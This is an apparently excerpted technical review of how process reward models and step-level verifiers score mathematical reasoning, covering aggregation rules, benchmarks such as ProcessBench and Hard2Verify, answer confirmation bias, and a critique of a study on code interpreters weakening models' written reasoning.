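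Writing critiques makes generative PRMs slower. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured about 0.03 seconds per solution for a generative PRM with ten critiques and 0.0005 seconds for an ordinary PRM, a 61-fold difference. They also found that generative PRMs were better than ordinary ones at choosing among solutions to maths problems, but worse on a set of questions from 14 subjects. One likely reason for the weaker result is that the filter for inconsistent critiques had removed many long solutions from the training data.

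A critique makes the model more likely to notice an error in a step, and a person can read it to see why a step failed. It may not help with missing steps, because the model is still instructed to judge one step at a time.

### From step scores to one number

A PRM gives a solution as many scores as it has steps, so researchers need a rule for combining them. There are four common ones:

- The *minimum* takes the lowest step score. The *Math-Shepherd* researchers use it, following the OpenAI team that released PRM800K.
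- The *product* multiplies all the scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the solution has no errors. Zhang and colleagues use this rule by default.
- The *mean* averages the scores. Li and colleagues use it for their standard PRM.
- The *last-step* rule takes only the final score. This suits PRMs that estimate the chance of eventual success, because the last estimate takes the whole solution into account.

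A pass-or-fail verdict also needs a threshold, often 0.5. Failing a solution if any step scores below the threshold is the same as applying the threshold to its lowest step score.

The table applies the four rules to three solutions with illustrative scores. The six-step proof scores 0.98, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.96. Its lowest score is for step 3, which doesn't explain the choice of pairing. The search solution, which tries values of n by computer, scores 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.40, with the lowest score for its claim that the list is complete. The third solution has 30 sound steps, each scored 0.97.

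| Solution | Minimum | Product | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-step proof | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Search solution | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Sound 30-step solution | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the minimum and last-step rules classify all three solutions correctly. The product rule fails all three, including the two sound ones, and the mean rule passes all three. At a threshold of 0.7, the minimum rule would also fail the six-step proof. If the PRM had given the search solution's last claim a 0.90, all four rules would have passed that solution, because no rule can detect a flaw that the step scores don't reflect.

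An example from *Math-Shepherd* shows how a threshold can reject a solution at the wrong step. In a problem about an arithmetic sequence, a solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d. The PRM scored this step 0.53 and two later steps, which relied on it, 0.38. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the solution but passes the step with the original mistake. An *outcome reward model*, which gives one score to a whole solution, did worse. It scored this solution 0.84 and a solution with the right answer 0.73.

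The best rule depends on the labels. When Zhang and colleagues used PRMs to choose among eight solutions, a model trained on rollout labels reached 66.7% accuracy with the last-step rule and 64.1% with the minimum. The model trained on human labels did better with the minimum (65.6%) than with the last step (64.7%). Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences between the four rules. But these tests only rank solutions to the same problem. A rule that barely changes the ranking can still change how many solutions pass a fixed threshold, as the product does in the table.

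Using the minimum step score doesn't guarantee that a PRM is judging the reasoning, either. Zhang and colleagues checked how often the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer. This happened in more than 40% of solutions for four of the 11 PRMs they examined, and in 26.8% for the PRM trained on human labels. The scores from those four may mainly reflect whether the answer looks right, which is of little use for comparing solutions that all have right answers.

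### "PRM accuracy" in the code-interpreter study

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report each model's *PRM accuracy* with and without a code interpreter. This figure describes the model's solutions, not how often the PRM is right. The PRM is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, the human-labelled model in the comparison above. It was the best of the four at detecting flawed solutions with right answers, but its accuracy on them was only 38.2%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues apply it only to solutions with right answers, so it probably misses many of the flaws they are looking for.

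They say they combine the step scores into an overall correctness score for each solution, but they don't name the rule or give a threshold. One of their checks refers to solutions that the PRM "classified" as correct, which implies a threshold. It is unclear whether PRM accuracy is the share of solutions that pass or the average score across all solutions. The difference can be large. If nine solutions score 0.6 and one scores 0.4, the share above 0.5 is 90% but the average is 58%.

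The check tested how the PRM responds to missing steps. The researchers took problems for which the PRM classified the solutions from both versions of a model as correct, deleted some steps at random, and scored the solutions again. They then counted how often the two verdicts still matched. Average agreement was 89% with 5% of the steps removed, 86% with 10% and 81% with 20%. They conclude that the comparison between the two versions is reasonably stable.

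The same result suggests that the PRM often fails to detect missing steps. If each shortened solution passes independently with the same probability, 81% agreement means that about 89% of solutions still pass with a fifth of their steps removed, or that only about 11% do, which seems less likely. Some deleted steps may have been unnecessary, but a measure meant to detect skipped reasoning should register many of the deletions. Reporting the share of shortened solutions that still passed would show whether most of them did.

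### Why long solutions score lower

If one bad step fails a solution, even a small rate of false alarms adds up. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects a fraction *a* of sound steps, and its errors are independent. A flawless solution with T steps then passes with probability:

P(pass) = (1 − a)ᵀ

If a PRM wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, it passes 90% of flawless 10-step solutions, 61% of flawless 50-step solutions and 37% of flawless 100-step solutions. To pass 90% of flawless 100-step solutions, it would need to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of correct steps.

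Real errors are probably not independent. A PRM that wrongly penalizes a certain notation may reject many steps in one solution and none in another, so more flawless solutions would pass than the formula predicts. The direction of the effect stays the same, because an extra step can lower the minimum step score but never raise it.

This affects any comparison between solutions of different lengths. At the same 1% rate per step, flawless 20-step solutions pass 82% of the time and flawless 30-step solutions pass 74% of the time. If a code interpreter lengthened solutions from 20 steps to 30, PRM accuracy would fall by eight percentage points even though the quality of the reasoning hadn't changed.

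Formatting alone can have the same effect. Zhang et al. and Lee et al. start a new step at each blank line, so a model that uses more blank lines gets more steps. Zhao et al. avoid this method because it can split solutions too finely, and have the model number its own steps instead.

Taking the mean removes this penalty but hides errors in long solutions. If one fatal step scores 0.05 and all the others score 0.95, the mean is 0.86 for a 10-step solution and 0.94 for a 100-step one.

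Lee and colleagues derived a more general result. If the errors in a PRM's step scores have some minimum average size and are only weakly correlated, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the solution's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Under the product rule, for example, the logarithm of the solution's score is the sum of the logarithms of the step scores, so each step adds its own error to the total. For an outcome reward model, the error has a limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length.

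They then measured the effect on questions from 14 subjects, with solutions of 1 to 162 steps. As solutions got longer, both ordinary and generative PRMs became considerably worse than outcome reward models at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer solutions often belong to harder questions, but that affects both PRMs and outcome reward models, so difficulty alone doesn't easily explain the widening gap.

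They also found that generative PRMs improved less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but ordinary PRMs showed almost no such relationship (−0.06). On maths problems, ordinary PRMs still did better overall than ordinary outcome reward models. Length is therefore a reason to compare solutions with similar numbers of steps, but not to abandon step scores.

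### Solutions that correct themselves

Reasoning models often make a mistake, notice it and go back. Rollout labels tend to give the mistaken step a high score because later steps can correct it. Under the minimum rule, however, a low PRM score for that step gives the whole solution a low score, even if the mistake is later corrected. The last-step rule would avoid this penalty, provided that the PRM's score for the last step reflected the correction.

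Training gives a PRM little chance to learn about corrections. If the labels stop at the first error, the training data contains no steps labeled good after a bad one. The *VersaPRM* rubric allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, but this has no effect if training discards every step after the mistake.

Lee and colleagues tested this with ProcessBench solutions that contain at least one incorrect step but reach the right answer, 15.3% of the total. PRMs did particularly badly at classifying these as correct, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. Outcome reward models did better, and improved with size. To check whether the outcome reward models relied only on the answers, the researchers replaced the steps before the answer with steps from other solutions. Performance dropped significantly, so the models relied at least partly on the reasoning.

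However, an incorrect step followed by a right answer is also the usual sign of a false-positive solution. The mistake was corrected in some of these solutions, while others may have reached the right answer by luck or through errors that cancelled out. The test counts a PRM as wrong for rejecting either kind. This is reasonable if the goal is right answers, but a PRM used to judge reasoning should reject an uncorrected error. Separate figures for the two groups would make the result more informative.

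Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that, without tools, GPT-4.1-mini had a PRM accuracy of 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 only 57.5%. They suspect that long, self-correcting solutions affected these results, and cite Lee and colleagues' work as a possible explanation. GPT-5's solutions might also contain more invalid steps, or use methods unlike those in the PRM's training data. Step scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but experts could by reading a sample of the solutions the PRM rejected.

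## How well step-level verifiers find errors

A low PRM score can mean that the reasoning is bad or that the PRM is wrong. To find out how often PRMs are wrong, researchers test them on solutions in which experts have already located the errors. The same tests work for any *step-level verifier*, a system that marks which steps of a solution are wrong, such as a PRM or a language model instructed to check each step. A verifier raises a *false alarm* when it marks sound reasoning as flawed, and *misses an error* when it marks flawed reasoning as sound.

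### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sources, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions. For each solution, the verifier must either name the first wrong step or report that every step is correct.

Three experts with doctoral-level mathematics labelled each solution, and up to two more joined them until three agreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mainly because no three experts agreed. The discarded solutions were probably the hardest to judge, so scores on the rest may overstate how well the verifiers find errors.

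The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies:

F1 = 2 × E × S ÷ (E + S)

F1 is the harmonic mean of E, the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier identifies the correct first error, and S, the share of sound solutions that it passes. It stays close to the lower of the two numbers. On a test with 50 flawed solutions and 50 sound ones, a verifier that passes everything has E = 0% and S = 100%, so its F1 is 0 even though it judges half of the solutions correctly. A verifier with E = 40% and S = 90% has an F1 of 55, while the ordinary average would be 65.

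Some verifiers are heavily biased toward passing or rejecting solutions. On Omni-MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 98.3% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 0.9% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 1.8. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 0.8% of the sound solutions, and its F1 was 1.6.

A verifier gets credit on a flawed solution only if it identifies the first wrong step. If it rejects the solution at step 2 but the first error is at step 4, it gets no credit. F1 may therefore understate how well a PRM can pass or fail whole solutions.

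### Results on harder problems

The table gives F1 scores from the original study. The first three verifiers are PRMs and the last two are prompted language models.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork PRM (7B) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
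| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |

Every verifier did worse on the olympiad problems, but the existing PRMs' scores dropped the most. Zheng and colleagues concluded that these PRMs typically don't generalise beyond GSM8K and MATH. They suspected the cause was training on rollout labels, which record whether continuing from a step eventually leads to the right answer rather than whether the step is valid.

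The PRM trained on human labels, which Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also used, performed better. On Omni-MATH, it still found the first error in only 29.8% of flawed solutions, though it accepted 86.3% of the error-free ones.

PRMs have improved since. Zhang and colleagues later trained two PRMs on the steps where rollouts and an LLM judge agreed, and these averaged 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 PRMs, and the 72-billion-parameter PRM still had the highest score. The best prompted model in that paper was Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 83.4, or 84.4 when it could reason at length first. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72.7 to 80.1.

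None of these scores beats o1-mini's 87.9 from the original study, but the two studies ran their models differently, and the newer one left out the strongest models of late 2026. Scores near 100 may be impossible for any verifier, because some expert labels are probably wrong, especially on olympiad problems.

On *LSR-Ben*, which covers science and logic, PRMs and language models made different mistakes. The four best PRMs missed the first error in 52.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 26.6% for the four best language models. The language models more often flagged a correct step before the first error (28.6% against 22.7%). This difference may not hold in mathematics, although the human-labelled PRM above also missed errors far more often than it raised false alarms.

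### What PRMBench and Hard2Verify add

ProcessBench does not label steps after the first error. *PRMBench* (2025) has a label for every step, with about 80,000 labels on more than 6,000 problems, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). It also sorts errors into three groups: *simplicity* (redundant and circular steps), *soundness* (incorrect steps), and *sensitivity* (subtler faults such as a missing condition).

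PRMBench used a language model to insert errors of each type into correct solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that such errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

The choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Skywork's 7B PRM scored higher than the human-labelled one on PRMBench (65.1 to 58.3) but lower on ProcessBench (42.1 to 56.5). The two benchmarks calculate their scores differently, so only the order is comparable, but choosing a PRM from either one alone would be risky.

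Hard2Verify is closer to current use. Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from olympiads held in 2024 or later and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Experts graded 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. A step failed if it was wrong, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without enough justification. Most of the solutions (78.5%) answer open-ended questions such as proofs, so a verifier usually can't rely on recognising the final answer.

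Under the strict standard, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no wrong step.

The next table compares scores for finding the first error. Both benchmarks use the same formula for this task.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Skywork PRM (7B) | 42.1 | 8.4 |
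| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 58.0 | 2.5 |

Llama's two accuracies on Hard2Verify average 49.4%, but its F1 is only 2.5, so one accuracy must be about 1% and the other about 98%. Pandit and colleagues explain that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct.

GPT-5 had the best score, 69.7, though it had written some of the solutions itself. Verifiers did better when they only had to say whether a whole solution was correct. On that task GPT-5 scored 89.5 and the 72B PRM 64.9. The problems, the models that wrote the solutions and the grading standard all differ from ProcessBench, so it isn't clear which difference accounts for most of the drop.

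### Why picking the best of N answers is a misleading test

Before ProcessBench, researchers mostly tested PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, which depends only on the final answer of the chosen solution. A PRM can do well on this test without finding any errors.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to the consecutive-integers problem. Six list all three sets, and the other two omit {6, …, 11}. The PRM gets full credit for choosing any of the six, even one that relies on a computer search and gives no proof, so it only has to identify the likely answer.

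Models that are similarly good at choosing answers can differ greatly at finding errors. Majority voting, which doesn't evaluate steps, chose answers better than nine of the 11 PRMs that Zhang and colleagues compared. An outcome reward model chose a right answer 68.9% of the time, and their best PRM did so 69.3% of the time. On ProcessBench, where the researchers had the outcome reward model score the solution one step at a time, its F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3.

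Best-of-N scores also vary little between PRMs. At least one of the eight answers was right on only 74.7% of the problems, so no PRM could score higher than that, and all 11 scored between 61.6% and 69.3%. Their ProcessBench scores ranged from 26.6 to 78.3. Best-of-N is a reasonable test for someone who wants a PRM to select answers, but it is weak evidence of whether the PRM can judge reasoning.

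### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test in which recognising the answer is no help. They took correct solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench and gave each one of four flaws, leaving the answer unchanged:

- *Missing premise*: they deleted a fact from the question, so the solution relies on information that the question doesn't give.
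- *Missing reasoning*: they deleted an essential step from the solution.
- *Shuffled reasoning*: they put the steps in random order.
- *Circular reasoning*: a language model rewrote the solution to assert the answer in academic language without deriving it.

This produced 1,001 flawed solutions, which the researchers checked by hand. Verifiers graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. They also graded 861 sound solutions and 861 in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong.

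The nine reasoning models in the study each solved at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. As graders, they each gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on solutions that reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of these, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, 83.4%. The researchers call this difference between solving and grading the *production-evaluation gap*.

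People had a smaller gap than the models between solving problems and catching flawed solutions. In one test, 195 US adults solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers. But the test used only grade-school problems, which were also easier for the models than harder ones, so the human and model percentages aren't directly comparable.

Missing reasoning was the hardest flaw to detect. All the models did poorly on it, and people performed close to chance. In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 noted the omission but called it minor.

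Many teachers would agree with DeepSeek. The grading instructions list "logical leaps" as a fault, but none of their six sample grades shows a missing step. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect a different view of how much a solution can omit. That explanation doesn't apply to shuffled steps, which many models accepted even though the instructions include an example of them.

### The pull of a right answer on verifiers

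Sun, Yeo and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *answer confirmation bias*. On this account, a model works out the answer and, when the solution's answer matches, accepts steps it would otherwise reject.

The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. They often solved the problem first and then compared answers. Some overlooked the flaw, while others noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. For instance, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting it with an equation it didn't contain.

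The researchers also tested the effect of the answer directly in four open-weight models. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the steps unchanged. This changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts, depending on the model. Replacing the model's internal representation of the answer with that of the wrong answer, without changing the text, had a similar effect.

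The answer clearly influences the verdict. But a wrong answer is a new error, and a good verifier should reject the altered solution regardless of how it judges the steps. The changed verdicts alone therefore don't prove that the right answer had kept the models from penalising the original flaw. Better evidence is that, in their written evaluations after the internal change, the models excused or overlooked the reasoning flaws much less often and penalised them more. However, a language model classified these evaluations, and it agreed with human labels only about three-quarters of the time.

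PRMs showed a similar gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of flawed solutions with right answers. GPT-5 caught 51.6% of those flawed solutions, but it rejected fewer than 10% of sound solutions, while the PRM rejected about 21%.

The PRM caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with missing reasoning, and neither of the other two PRMs in the study did better on missing reasoning. This PRM also rejected 21% of sound solutions, which is a fairer baseline for the 49% than the chance level to which the researchers compare it. The difference suggests that the PRM detected some of the gaps. Changing the threshold would not catch many of the flawed solutions it missed, because their lowest step scores averaged above 0.8, similar to those of sound solutions.

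Right answers can't fully explain the PRM results, since the circular solutions had right answers too. Sun, Yeo and colleagues suggest that PRMs give too little weight to whether a step follows from earlier ones. They also suspect that rollout labels contribute to the problem, because a strong model can often finish a solution correctly despite a gap in the reasoning.

Results from Zhang and colleagues give the second idea some support. Their PRM trained on human labels located the first error in about 39% of all flawed ProcessBench solutions and in 38% of the flawed solutions with right answers. For a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, accuracy fell from about 13% to 4% between the same two groups. Part of that fall is because half of the flawed solutions with right answers come from Omni-MATH, the hardest source, but the PRM trained on human labels was tested on the same mix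 and its accuracy barely changed.

### Fluent wording and valid logic

A verifier might also accept bad reasoning because it reads well. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compared the scores that two 7B PRMs, from Skywork and Qwen, gave ProcessBench solutions before and after an edit.

Edits that changed only wording or length moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1. Edits that damaged logic had uneven effects. When the solution no longer matched the question, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed. When the steps contained false assumptions, some of Qwen's scores fell by almost 1, but many did not change. Skywork's penalties were weaker overall.

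This part of the researchers' evidence shows that a solution can keep a high score after its logic breaks, as long as it still reads like a solution. That is a narrower claim than their conclusion that PRMs work mainly as "fluency detectors". Rewording a solution barely affected its score, so there is little sign that these PRMs reward better prose. GPT-4o wrote the edits, so the reworded versions were probably fluent too, and the results don't show how a PRM would score a clumsy but valid argument.

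In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that removing the problem statement had little effect on reward models' scores, while changing numbers or disrupting the order of the reasoning changed them much more. A model that scores a solution almost the same without the question is mostly checking whether the solution is consistent with itself. The researchers suggest that such models may be better at ranking solutions than at verifying them.

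### Why the search solution is hard to catch

The computer-search solution is a difficult case for a verifier because its answer is right and its text is consistent, but it is missing an argument. Each of its statements is true, including the last, that the list of three sets is complete. A verifier that checks whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong, and one that solves the problem itself will get the same three sets. To catch the flaw, a verifier has to check whether the last statement follows from the others. ProcessBench instructed its annotators to count a missing justification as an error if it affects the validity of the solution, so by that standard the first error is in the last step.

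Showing the verifier more of the solution helps with some errors. The GPRM researchers built a PRM that judges each step using the later steps and its own earlier verdicts. In one of their comparisons, adding the later steps cut the share of errors that the PRM placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. The gain came largely from detours that looked wrong until a later step used them. The search solution has no later step that supplies the bound on n, so the verifier would still need to infer that the argument requires one.

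A small change to the example would show whether a verifier is judging the argument. Suppose the script stops at n = 5 instead of n = 1,000, prints only {1, …, 6} and {2, …, 7}, and the model again presents the list as complete. A verifier that has access to the correct answer will reject this solution. If it accepts the search up to 1,000, it is relying on the answer, because both solutions infer that the list is complete from a search that stops at an arbitrary point.

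## The measures applied together: models with and without a code interpreter

Fatahi Bayat and two colleagues at Megagon Labs, an AI research lab, used win rate, miss rate and PRM accuracy together to test whether a code interpreter makes a model's written reasoning worse even as the model gets more answers right. They released the study in November 2025 and published it at ACL 2026, a large computational linguistics conference.

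### The problems and the suspected fault

The researchers started with 3,472 problems from four competition collections. They used GPT-5 to classify each problem by whether Python would help to solve it and whether Python alone would be enough. They kept the 1,679 problems where code would help but not be enough, and called this set PyMath. They used 1,000 of these for evaluation and the rest for training experiments. About 900 of the 1,000 come from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

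Two of the researchers checked this filter by labelling 40 problems themselves. Both agreed with 76.2% (16 of 21) of GPT-5's "helpful but not sufficient" labels, so perhaps a quarter of PyMath doesn't belong there, though 21 problems are too few for a precise estimate.

Seven models attempted the problems with and without their developers' built-in interpreters. When the interpreter was available, each model could use it or not. Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% of the problems and GPT-5 on 73.7%. GPT-5, one of the seven models, also selected the problems and served as the judge.

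The researchers were looking for a fault called *tool-induced myopia*, in which access to a tool narrows a model's reasoning to what the tool can compute. The model may list cases instead of proving a claim, skip a derivation, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the solution also gives the derivation.

In one example, a "lame king" on a 7 × 7 grid moves like a chess king but can't move within its column. The task is to find the most cells it can visit without repeating one, starting from a corner. With the interpreter available, o4-mini gave the right answer, 43. But its solution included no proof that a longer path is impossible, only the claim that it is, along with a claim that a computer search or a hand-drawn zigzag would produce a path of 43 cells.

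The missing argument for the upper limit is that every move changes the column by one, so the king alternates between odd and even columns. The three even columns have 21 cells, so the king can visit at most those 21 and 22 cells in odd columns.

Tool-induced myopia is, by definition, a fault in reasoning caused by access to a tool. A reader can see that o4-mini didn't prove its upper limit, but can't tell whether it would have done so without Python. Only a comparison of the model with and without Python can provide evidence of that.

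### The results

Each cell in the table gives the percentage without the interpreter, then with it. Lower is better for miss rate, and higher is better for the other three measures.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Miss rate | Win rate | PRM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 58.6 → 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 54.4 → 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
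| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 49.0 → 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 56.0 → 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 52.7 → 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 54.6 → 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 41.3 → 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 52.4 → 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

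(The published table gives 37.6 and 45.9 for the first two averages without tools, but its own rows average 37.8 and 46.2.)

On average, models with the interpreter were more accurate but did worse on the three reasoning measures. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that the tool improves answers but makes reasoning worse.

The averages depend heavily on two models. o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 gained 19.3 and 12.5 percentage points of accuracy, while the other five gained 1.3 points on average. Claude Opus 4 also accounts for about half of the total fall in PRM accuracy.

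The effect should be smaller for a model that doesn't always use the interpreter. GPT-5 ran no code on 26.3% of the problems, and on those its solutions with and without the interpreter should be about equally likely to win. If the same share applies to the compared pairs, its base version must have won about 58% of the pairs where GPT-5 ran code to reach 56.0% overall.

### More tool calls and different errors

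The researchers report that reasoning got worse as models called the interpreter more often. This trend is consistent with tool use causing the fault, but problem difficulty could also explain it. A model struggling with a hard problem may run more code and also write a weaker argument.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in open models that used Python and web search. Attempts that used more compute were less often correct. The researchers also saw models call tools to confirm what they had already worked out, which needn't replace any reasoning. A better test would be to have a model solve the same problem many times, then compare the attempts with few tool calls to those with many.

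The comparison across the seven models is also inconclusive. Claude Opus 4 used code on almost every problem and had the largest fall in PRM accuracy, but its tool-using version also had the highest win rate of the seven.

The miss rate doesn't seem to depend on the length or complexity of the code. Across the models, its correlation with lines of code ranged from −0.09 to 0.22, and its correlation with the number of separate paths through the code ranged from −0.03 to 0.26. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

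GPT-5 also checked each solution for the four kinds of error in the win-rate rubric. With the interpreter, nearly all models made more errors of logic, assumption and creativity, but fewer errors of algebra and arithmetic. The share of solutions with no errors also fell. The drop in arithmetic errors is expected, since the interpreter does the arithmetic. The increase in the other errors fits the researchers' account.

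### Two models that won more often with tools

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues say that in tool-induced myopia, accuracy stays the same or rises, win rate and PRM accuracy fall, and miss rate rises. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern fully. GPT-4.1-mini also fits if its 1.3-point loss of accuracy counts as staying the same. With the interpreter, Gemini 2.0 Flash had a higher PRM accuracy, and o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 had higher win rates.

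The last two models also gained the most accuracy. Across all seven, the correlation between the gain in accuracy and the tool-using version's win rate is 0.73. Seven models is a very small sample, but the correlation raises the possibility that the judge was partly rewarding right answers.

That couldn't happen if the comparison covered only pairs in which both answers were right. The paper's description of its method says that all the reasoning measures cover only problems with correct final answers, but the paper is inconsistent about whether its main table follows this rule. The instructions for the public code, Megagon Labs' *TIM*, are also unclear on this point. The miss-rate command is for "correct solutions" and reads a file in which each answer has a correctness label. The example win-rate command reads the two response files from before that labelling step. The program may still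 filter the pairs another way, so the example doesn't prove that wrong answers entered the win rates.

The difference could change how we read the result for o4-mini. Suppose the win rate covers all 1,000 problems and the judge always prefers a right answer to a wrong one. Suppose also that only the base version is right on 5% of the problems and only the tool-using version on 24.3%, which matches the 19.3-point gain. To win 49.0% overall, the base version must win about 62% of the remaining pairs:

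5% + 70.7% × 0.62 = 49%

In that case o4-mini wouldn't be an exception, because its base version would usually win when both answers were right or both were wrong. Under the same assumptions, Claude Opus 4's base version would win about 47% of such pairs, so the tool-using version would still have a small advantage.

### Right answers to different problems

Restricting the measures to right answers separately for each version creates another difficulty, because the two averages then cover different problems.

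Without the interpreter, o4-mini solved 451 problems, and with it 644. The additional problems are probably harder, since o4-mini didn't solve them on its own. Suppose that with the interpreter it solved the same 451 problems again, still missing 45.5% of the reference steps, and that it missed 52.5% on the 193 additional problems. Its miss rate would then be:

(451 × 45.5% + 193 × 52.5%) ÷ 644 = 47.6%

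This is exactly the figure in the table, even though o4-mini's reasoning on the original 451 problems hasn't changed. A miss rate of 52.5% isn't unusual, since Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged more than that in both versions. The fall in o4-mini's PRM accuracy would disappear in the same way if the additional solutions averaged 54.6%.

This can't easily explain all of the results. To produce Claude Opus 4's 20.1-point fall in PRM accuracy, its 125 additional solutions would have to average only 12.8%. GPT-5 solved 44 more problems with the interpreter, and even a 100% miss rate on those would raise its average miss rate by less than 5 points. The explanation could still work for GPT-5 if the interpreter also made it fail many problems it had solved without it, because then the two sets of solved problems would differ by far more than 44.

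It is safer to compare only problems that both versions solved. The ProofRank benchmark in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* does this when it compares proofs for qualities such as brevity. Two models meet only on problems where both gave a right answer and a complete argument. When the researchers dropped this requirement, the five most accurate models lost rating in 18 of 20 cases, because their correct proofs now competed with simple but wrong ones. (A study of missing reasoning can't also require complete arguments, since it would throw out the very fault it wants to measure.)

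Another drawback of this method is that it leaves out the problems a model can solve only with the interpreter, which may be where the model relies on code the most. Those problems have no correct base solution to compare with, so researchers would need to judge the tool-using solution on its own.

### Sampling error

A win rate from a limited number of pairs is also subject to chance. If the base version wins a fraction *p* of *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is:

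margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-4.1's base version won 54.4% of its comparisons. With 200 pairs, the margin of error would be about 7 points (47.5% to 61.3%), so the two versions might be equally good. With 1,000 pairs, it would be about 3 points (51.3% to 57.5%), and the base version would have a small but clear advantage.

The number of pairs therefore matters, and it depends on whether the comparison included wrong answers. The number of problems where both answers are right can't exceed the number that the less accurate version solved. The table uses that maximum for each model.

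| Model | Base version's win rate | Most pairs with both answers right | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 287 | ±5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.4% | 246 | ±6.2 |
| o4-mini | 49.0% | 451 | ±4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 56.0% | 675 | ±3.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 52.7% | 243 | ±6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6% | 454 | ±4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.3% | 280 | ±5.8 |

With these numbers, the base version has a clear advantage for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. The tool-using version has a clear advantage for Claude Opus 4. The other three results are compatible with no difference. If the win rates cover all 1,000 problems instead, the differences for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also become clear, but the comparison then includes wrong answers and so mixes reasoning with accuracy. The smaller comparison avoids this but has wider margins of error.

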